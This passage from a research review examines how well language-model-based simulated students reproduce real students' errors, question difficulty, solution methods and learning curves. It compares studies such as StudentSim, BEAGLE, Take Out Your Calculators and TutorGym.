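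*StudentSim* also starts from real records, but it produces a separate model for each student. It first trains one small model on the pooled records of many students, then continues training a copy on each student's own work. In mathematics, the pool had 23,400 records from 200 students, and each of the 15 test students then contributed 153. Without the pool, a model would have to learn how students in general go wrong from one student's few records.

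This worked best in chess, where each player had 1,000 records. The models predicted a player's exact move 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4 and 45.4% for Maia2, a program that predicts human moves from a player's rating. In one position, three players made three different moves, and their simulators reproduced all three, while Maia2 predicted the same move for everyone. The advantage over GPT-5.4 was much smaller in mathematics, which may be partly because the chess players had more than six times as many records.

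The researchers also used a chess simulator to train a tutor, rewarding advice that led the simulated player to a better move. Competitive players found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of this tutor's responses, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 75.7% for a tutor with no such training. But the first tutor's training also penalised descriptions that didn't match the board, and the GPT-5.4 version's training didn't, so the better simulation may not be the main reason for the gap. The experiment used the pooled model, so it doesn't show that simulating individual students improves a tutor.

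None of these models represents learning over a long period. *StudentSim* covers a student's answer and one revision, and describes modeling how students learn and forget over many sessions as the next step.

### Keeping the state outside the model

The second route leaves the language model unchanged. An and colleagues used it for their simulated SAT students, with a separate program choosing each answer before the language model explained it. They call the method a Stochastic Student Knowledge Graph.

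A language model extracted 864 facts from an open algebra textbook, and people checked them. Each fact links two things, such as "translating a sentence" and "locate the equals word". There are 461 definitions, 302 steps in a procedure, and 101 facts about which method to use. A simulated student is a list of 864 probabilities, one for each fact. The values are between 0.5 and 0.7 for an average student and between 0.1 and 0.3 for a struggling one. A language model and a human reviewer also listed the facts needed to solve each SAT question.

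To answer a question, the program makes two random draws for each required step. The first decides whether the student knows the step, and the second whether a student who knows it slips, with a probability of 0.05. The student succeeds only if every step that counts goes right:

P(all steps right) = p₁(1 − s) × p₂(1 − s) × … × pₙ(1 − s)

Here p is the student's probability of knowing each step and s is the chance of a slip. A strong student with p = 0.9 on every step and s = 0.05 has a probability of (0.9 × 0.95)³, or 0.63, of getting through three steps, and 0.39 of getting through six. Definitions aren't part of this product, so a student who forgets what a variable is will sound hesitant in the explanation but can still get the answer right.

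This last rule raised accuracy by 14 to 19.5 percentage points, depending on the student. As a side effect of requiring every step to succeed, one simulated student who knew the early chapters well and the later ones badly did worst on questions that mixed the two, because those questions have more steps.

One control was a program that made the same number of mistakes but scattered them at random. It matched the graph's accuracy almost exactly for every student, but its errors were less concentrated on the weak skills. With the graph, the student with weak foundations made errors 22 percentage points more often on the weak skill than on the others, compared with 6 points for the random control. For the student who was weak on later chapters, the figures were 8 and 0. A simulator judged only by how often its students are right could therefore be no better than one that makes errors at random.

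The errors fall in the right places because the program puts them there. The test confirms that the design works as intended and that prompting didn't achieve the same effect. No prompted version had a gap of more than 3 points.

### Is this the older explicit model with better prose?

Most of the graph's method for modelling the student is old. The slip comes from Bayesian knowledge tracing, and the rule that one missing skill makes the answer wrong comes from a family of test models that dates from around 2001. The language model helps build the graph and writes the explanation, but it doesn't determine whether the student goes wrong.

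The graph specifies a student's errors less fully than BUGGY did. BUGGY's bugs give a definite answer to any subtraction problem, but the graph mostly records which facts a student lacks, and a missing fact doesn't determine what the student does instead. A failed step can determine the wrong option, but it did so in only 19 of 1,895 simulated answers, about 2% of the wrong ones. The program picked the other wrong options at random, and the language model then had to explain them. Its explanations always agreed with the chosen answers, but that isn't evidence that a student would reason that way.

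The graph also has the older models' main drawback, which is that each new question needs its own list of facts and its own map of wrong options. An and colleagues name this manual work as their first limitation. Language models reduce the work, since they can propose the facts for a person to check.

A direct comparison in programming suggests that better prose can still be worth having. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) simulates a beginner writing Python programs for physics problems. One part of the simulator, fitted to logs of real students, determines whether the student is planning, writing code or debugging, and for how long. Another part tracks each skill with Bayesian knowledge tracing and can mark a skill as blocked, which means that the student doesn't know the idea exists and can discover it only from a tutor's hint, not by practice.

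They compared this system with SimStudent, an older program that learns rules from demonstrations, and with a plainly prompted model. They measured the share of errors that recurred later in the session and had a language model rate how realistic the work looked.

| Simulated student | Errors that recur | Realism rating | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.8% | 1.18 | 100% |
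| SimStudent | 92.0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| BEAGLE | 86.2% | 2.44 | 10% |

SimStudent and BEAGLE repeat their errors at similar rates, but SimStudent never solves the task and doesn't look like a person at work. BEAGLE looks much more like a student. When 71 people tried to tell BEAGLE's sessions from real ones, they were right 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give. The recurrence rates need a comparison with real beginners, because a simulated student that repeats 86% of its errors may repeat more than they do.

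BEAGLE also shows how to keep the model's own knowledge out of the simulated student's work. Wang and colleagues use one prompt to decide what the student will try and another to write the code, which has to follow the plan even when it is wrong. The program also hides the details of error messages while the student is working impulsively. When they merged the two prompts, the model could again quietly fix its deliberate mistakes.

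An outside record can therefore determine how a simulated student answers the questions it lists, but a conversation soon moves beyond them. If a teacher asks something the record doesn't cover, the language model has to answer from its own knowledge, which includes the right method. BEAGLE limits this problem by controlling what the model sees and what plan it follows. An and colleagues tested the graph only on multiple-choice questions, where the problem doesn't arise.

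## Do simulated classes behave like real ones?

A simulator that is often wrong about individual pupils could still be right about a class. Suppose 60 of 100 real pupils solve 182 − 125. A simulator gives wrong answers for 20 of those 60 and right answers for 20 of the other 40. It misjudges 40 pupils but still produces 60 right answers, and that total may be all a test writer needs. The errors cancel only if they go in both directions. If one language model plays every pupil and tends to give the right answer, 57, too often, simulating a bigger class will not reduce the error in the share of right answers.

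### Using a simulated class to find the hard questions

Publishers try out new test questions on real students to learn how hard they are, which can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. *Take Out Your Calculators* tests whether a simulated class could do some of this work. The researchers collected 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the US government gives to representative samples of students in grades 4, 8 and 12. NAEP publishes the share of students who answered each question correctly. The simulation works like this:

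1. A prompt tells the model that it is a student in a given grade at one of NAEP's four levels (Below Basic, Basic, Proficient or Advanced) and describes what students at that level can do.
2. The model answers each question as 300 such students, of whom 75 are Below Basic, 105 Basic, 75 Proficient and 45 Advanced.
3. A program marks the answers. The share that are right is the simulated success rate.
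4. The researchers fit an item response model to the marks, which gives an ability for each of the four levels and a difficulty for each question.

The estimated abilities rose from Below Basic to Advanced, so the roles had some effect. The difficulty estimates from the best family of models, Google's Gemma, separated easy questions from hard ones with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.90. But the last step, fitting the item response model, can't add much information about which questions are harder. Every simulated student answers every question, so this kind of model ranks the questions in the same order as their success rates.

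The main result is the correlation between simulated and real success rates. The table also shows how many of the questions each model solved when it wasn't playing a student.

| Model | Solved by the model itself | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
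| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Averaging three of the Gemma models raised the correlations to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82. If success rates roughly follow a bell curve, a simulation with correlations this high would pick the harder of two questions about 77% to 81% of the time. The researchers seem to have chosen the three models because they did well on these same questions, so the figures may be slightly too high. Averaging all ten models, which involves no such choice, gave 0.72 to 0.74.

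### Why asking directly did worse

The researchers also asked each model what percentage of students in the grade would answer correctly. The correlations fell between −0.14 and 0.15, even for GPT-4o. They argue that difficulty depends on who is answering, so a single guess about a question leaves out the differences between students. The simulation also makes the model attempt the question hundreds of times. A problem with several steps probably gives a role-played weak student more chances to go wrong, much as it does a real one.

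Direct estimates aren't always this poor. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from four exams. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with actual difficulty, and 0.41 on SAT mathematics. GPT-4o reached 0.55 on the SAT questions. Li and colleagues gave the models the right answer and compared the ratings with the SAT's three difficulty labels instead of exact success rates. Either difference might explain part of the gap.

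### Do weaker models make better pupils?

*Take Out Your Calculators* concludes that models that do worse on the questions simulate students better. This may be because a model that solves 93% of the questions makes too few errors to show which ones are hard. Li and colleagues found the same problem when they treated their 21 models as a class. Of the questions that were hardest for students, 32% in SAT mathematics and 70% on the US medical licensing exam were solved by more than 90% of the models.

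But the table supports only part of the conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B solved fewer questions than Gemma 3 27B and was the worst simulator, and the weakest Gemma simulated students worse than the stronger Gemma models did. A model has to fail when its role calls for it, not just be able to fail. For example, one task was to pick the expression that is *not* equal to 2 × 5 × 8. Llama's Below Basic student said that 2 × 5 × 8 is 40 and that "two times forty" was the expression that didn't match, but then chose the correct answer, ten times sixteen.

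The effect of the simulated students' names is harder to explain, since a name doesn't change how hard a question is. With 50 students played by Gemma 2 9B, giving them varied first names raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72. When all 50 shared one name, the grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 with the name Eun to 0.77 with Inaaya. The researchers can't tell whether the names trigger stereotypes or just make the answers more varied.

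They also tried the method on 150 of Eedi's British questions, where the correlation was only 0.31, equivalent to picking the harder of two questions 59% of the time. A model trained on other Eedi questions did slightly worse, at 0.28. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a similar figure, 0.35, for simulated students answering questions from a database course. NAEP's questions are public, so the models' training data may have included them. The researchers point out that a model that had memorised the success rates would have done well when asked for them directly, but this doesn't explain why the method worked so much better on NAEP.

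### The right difficulty from the wrong mistakes

The same simulated classes matched real students' most popular wrong answer on only 31% to 47% of the questions. Guessing at random among the wrong answers would match a quarter to a third of the time, so the lowest scores are about as good as guessing. The paper calls the results modestly above chance, but it puts chance at 20% to 25% by counting the right answer as one of the choices.

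A simulation can get a question's difficulty right and students' mistakes wrong, because the success rate depends on how often the working fails, while the most popular wrong answer depends on how it fails. In one question, Kirstin wants a $240 flute and has saved $20 a week for three weeks, and students have to work out how many more weeks she needs to save (the answer is 9). Gemma's simulated Below Basic student said that 20 times 3 is 50, lost track of the subtraction and picked 12 because it was the highest option. A real child may well miss this question too, but probably not in that way. The prompt specifies a skill level but no misconceptions, so it gives the model no particular mistake to make.

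### A study that seems to disagree

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) used questions from the same national assessment in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* and reached a much more negative conclusion. Sparks (2025) reported on the paper for Education Week in *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students*. Kochmar told the newspaper that models are strongly primed to answer correctly, which makes it hard to get wrong answers from them and harder still to get a particular pattern of wrong answers.

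The study gave 11 models 249 mathematics and 240 reading questions. It worked out each question's difficulty from the share of real students who got it right, p:

b = ln((1 − p)/p)

A question that half the students get right has a difficulty of 0, and one that 27% get right has a difficulty of about 1. The researchers then estimated each model's ability on the same scale from its right and wrong answers, and converted that estimate into a percentile among real students. A perfect simulation of the average student would be at the 50th percentile.

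They tested the models with no role and with three prompts that told them to be an average student in the grade. The most detailed prompt told the model to consider whether such a student would get the question right and, if not, to give the likeliest wrong answer. These are some of the grade 4 percentiles:

| Model | Mathematics, no role | Mathematics, as a 4th-grader | Reading, no role | Reading, as a 4th-grader |
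|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 99.8 | 75.3 | 99.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 67.9 |

When the models were given a student role, the strongest ones' scores hardly changed, while Qwen dropped from near the top of the class to near the bottom. GPT-3.5 matched the average 4th-grader well in mathematics but scored at the 12th percentile as an 8th-grader. Mistral 7B came closest to the average, scoring between the 49th and 69th percentiles in all six combinations of grade and subject, though it was already near the average in mathematics without a role. The researchers concluded that no model and prompt reliably matched the average student across grades and subjects.

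This doesn't contradict the classroom study, because the two measure different things. A correlation depends on the order and spacing of the question scores, not their overall level. Suppose real students get three questions right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, and a simulated class scores 98%, 90% and 80%. The correlation is above 0.99, although the simulated class averages 89% and the real one 60%. A program that had a 60% chance of getting each question right would match the real class's average but reveal nothing about which questions are hard.

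The studies also simulated students differently. Srivatsa and colleagues had each model play one average student, who gets a question either right or wrong. *Take Out Your Calculators* simulated hundreds of students at four levels, so a question could have a success rate of, for example, 40% or 70%. It didn't report whether the simulated success rates were too high.

### Testing the score and the order together

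Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with real ones, using Norwegian reading tests that 2,359 pupils took in grades 4 to 6. They set aside half the classes and created 1,198 simulated pupils to match the other half. Each simulated pupil got the same questions as a particular real pupil.

The real pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly. Six language models, told to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader who may make mistakes, scored 96% to 99%. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, and GPT-5.4 scored 97%. The models' results also correlated only weakly with question difficulty, at 0.24 to 0.33. Results from real classes that the researchers had set aside had a correlation of 0.90 with those of the other real pupils, which shows what a good simulation could achieve.

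Random guessing reached 0.41, higher than any of the role-played classes, probably because the test mixed true-or-false questions with ones where pupils had to tick every correct box. A guesser does far worse on the second kind, and so did the pupils.

To lower the simulated scores, the researchers randomly changed a model's right answers to wrong ones until the class average matched the real one. The correlation with question difficulty fell to nearly zero, because the random changes didn't depend on which questions were hard.

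Limiting what the model could remember worked better. In one version, the model read the text once, wrote down at most four facts, and answered from those facts alone. With the best model, the simulated class's average score came within 3 percentage points of the real class's. In another version, the model searched the text for two facts relevant to each question. This raised the correlation with difficulty to as much as 0.46 but left the scores much too high. Neither version did well on both measures.

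When the program kept four random facts instead of the most important ones, the results were about as good. Balog and Bakken therefore claim only that limiting the amount of information helps, not that the method reproduces how a child reads and remembers.

These results suggest that most of the errors don't average out. Simulated pupils played by one model share its knowledge, and Li and colleagues found that even different models agreed with one another about difficulty more than they agreed with students. Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging difficulty ratings over several roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, but the researchers attribute this to smoothing out random variation rather than to successful simulation. Some of the gain from larger simulated classes may have the same cause.

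### Do the right answers look like students' answers?

A simulated class that scores the same as a real one might still solve the problems differently. *Can LLMs simulate the same correct solutions to free-response math problems* (Asano, Litman and Walker, 2025) compared 404 solutions by American undergraduates with 5,838 by language models. The students were teaching ratio problems to a robot called Emma, who needs waterproof paint to go swimming. Her legs have a surface area of 6 square inches and take 2 ounces of paint, and her arms take 1 ounce for every 3 square inches. The task is to find the surface area of her body, which takes 3 ounces.

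The answer is 9 square inches. About 78% of the students used the ratio of 1 to 3 and multiplied by three, and 16% started from the 6 and the 2. None used the valid method of working out that each square inch takes a third of an ounce. GPT-4o mini often used this kind of reasoning when the researchers translated the problems into other languages to get more varied solutions.

Even the best way of prompting missed 27% of the students' methods. Having two copies of a model propose solutions and criticise each other's produced the most variety. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 gave about four different solutions per problem this way, compared with 2.7 from the students, but around 40% of the models' solutions used methods that no student had used.

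Asano and colleagues also measured the share of the model's solutions that would have to change to match the students' mix. It was usually around 0.5. The lowest was 0.20, but that came from a method that often failed to solve 6 of the 13 problem steps. There were few students, and a wider group might have used more ways to solve the problems. The students also saw tables of ratios that the models received only as text.

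### Simulating stronger and weaker students

In *Embracing Imperfection*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to build a varied simulated class from records of real students. They collected 50 Python exercises from each of 100 students. For each student, a language model read 40 of the exercises and recorded which programming concepts the student had handled well or badly. It used that record to predict in words what the student would do on a new exercise, then wrote code to match the prediction and revised it up to three times.

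In a test on 15 students, GPT-4o using the full method predicted with 94% accuracy whether a student would solve an exercise. Five simpler ways of using the student's records scored 44% to 47%, worse than random guessing. With three other language models, the full method scored 56% to 65%. The comparison didn't include a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome, and 94% is far above the accuracy of any forecast of real students' answers in the knowledge-tracing comparisons, so another team should repeat the test.

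The simulated code also resembled the real code less for weaker students. Correct programs are easier to imitate than a particular student's mistakes. A class built this way would be least accurate about the students who most need help.

### Do simulated students learn at a human rate?

Wu and colleagues used exercises that each student had finished within a week, so that they could assume the student's knowledge stayed the same. A lesson is meant to change it. Researchers usually check simulated learning with a learning curve, which plots how often students go wrong on a skill against how often they have practised it. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* describes the usual shape, the power law of practice, in which students improve quickly at first and then more slowly. A common formula is:

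error rate on attempt N = A × N^(−b)

If A is 0.4 and b is 0.5, students go wrong 40% of the time on the first attempt, 28% on the second, 20% on the fourth and 13% on the ninth.

*TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 30 tutoring programs that 192 people had also used. At each step, the model entered an answer and the tutor marked it. If the model got stuck, the tutor showed it the step. The program added each attempt and its mark to the model's next prompt, which had room for about 20 to 30 attempts. Each model worked through 3 to 10 problems per tutor, five times.

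The models' average error rates fell much as the students' did. The researchers call this "remarkably human-like", but they compared the error curves by eye and don't report a measure of the difference. The curves also average over every skill in all 30 tutors, which could hide large differences on individual skills.

The researchers also doubt that the models were learning mathematics. The examples in the prompt don't change the model permanently, and the researchers suspect that they mostly showed where to type each answer and in what order. The model may therefore make fewer errors over time only because it is learning how to use the screen, not the skill a student would be learning. Explaining the screen to the model beforehand would help test this. If its error rate then started low and stayed there, the original improvement had little to do with the skill.

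A simulated student can also appear to make progress in a trial lesson for reasons unrelated to the teaching. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) warns that a simulated student with severe ADHD symptoms may give more focused and organised answers as a conversation goes on, because training rewarded the model for such answers.

Older programs have a better record. Weitekamp and colleagues cite simulated learners that reproduced students' learning curves without being fitted to student data, and others that predicted the results of teaching experiments. These programs, which include relatives of SimStudent, don't start out knowing the subject.

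### What simulated classes can be used for

Screening test questions is the best-supported use of simulated classes, because researchers have compared the results with thousands of real students' answers. A publisher with 500 draft questions in school mathematics could use a simulated class to estimate which are easiest and hardest, then try a balanced selection on real students. *Take Out Your Calculators* suggests 50 simulated students for quick drafts and 300 for a final check. A class of 300 students simulated with Gemma 2 9B answered all 631 questions in under five hours on one graphics processor.

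The publisher would still need real students to set the scores. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a national Brazilian test of 1,031 questions whose difficulty ten models systematically underestimated. It also notes that simulated students vary too little, which makes the estimates least reliable for easy questions that nearly all of them get right. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) argues that finding the questions that separate strong students from weak ones is harder still, because that depends on how success changes with ability. The publisher also should not use simulated classes to choose distractors.

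Srivatsa and colleagues recommend three checks before a model is used in place of students. Its ability should be close to the grade average, rise from one grade to the next, and stay stable when the prompt changes. Their main definition of "close" is within one unit of the average, which on their scale runs from about the 16th to the 84th percentile. That is a loose standard, and they describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

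For training human tutors, what the simulated students say and do matters more than whether their class score is realistic. Asano and colleagues recommend typical solutions for new teachers and a wider range for testing software, which has to work for unusual students too. Teachers have judged how realistic simulated students seem, but none of these studies measures whether practising with them helps teachers teach real pupils better. To find out, researchers could randomly assign trainees to practise with simulated students or to spend the same time on something else, then compare how much their real pupils learn.

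The evidence for training AI tutors on simulated students has a similar gap. In *StudentSim*'s chess study, players rated the tutor's advice, but nobody measured whether people who followed it improved.

The most ambitious use of simulated classes is trying out lessons. John Self, a founder of the field, imagined using simulated learners to test tutoring software, much as engineers use wind tunnels. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers using simulators to compare kinds of support before taking them into classrooms, and identifies the drift from novice to expert as a threat to the results. For this use, a simulated class would only need to rank lessons correctly, even if its scores were wrong. Researchers could test that by simulating past teaching experiments whose results the models hadn't read, and counting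 how often the lesson that worked better with real students also worked better in the simulated class.
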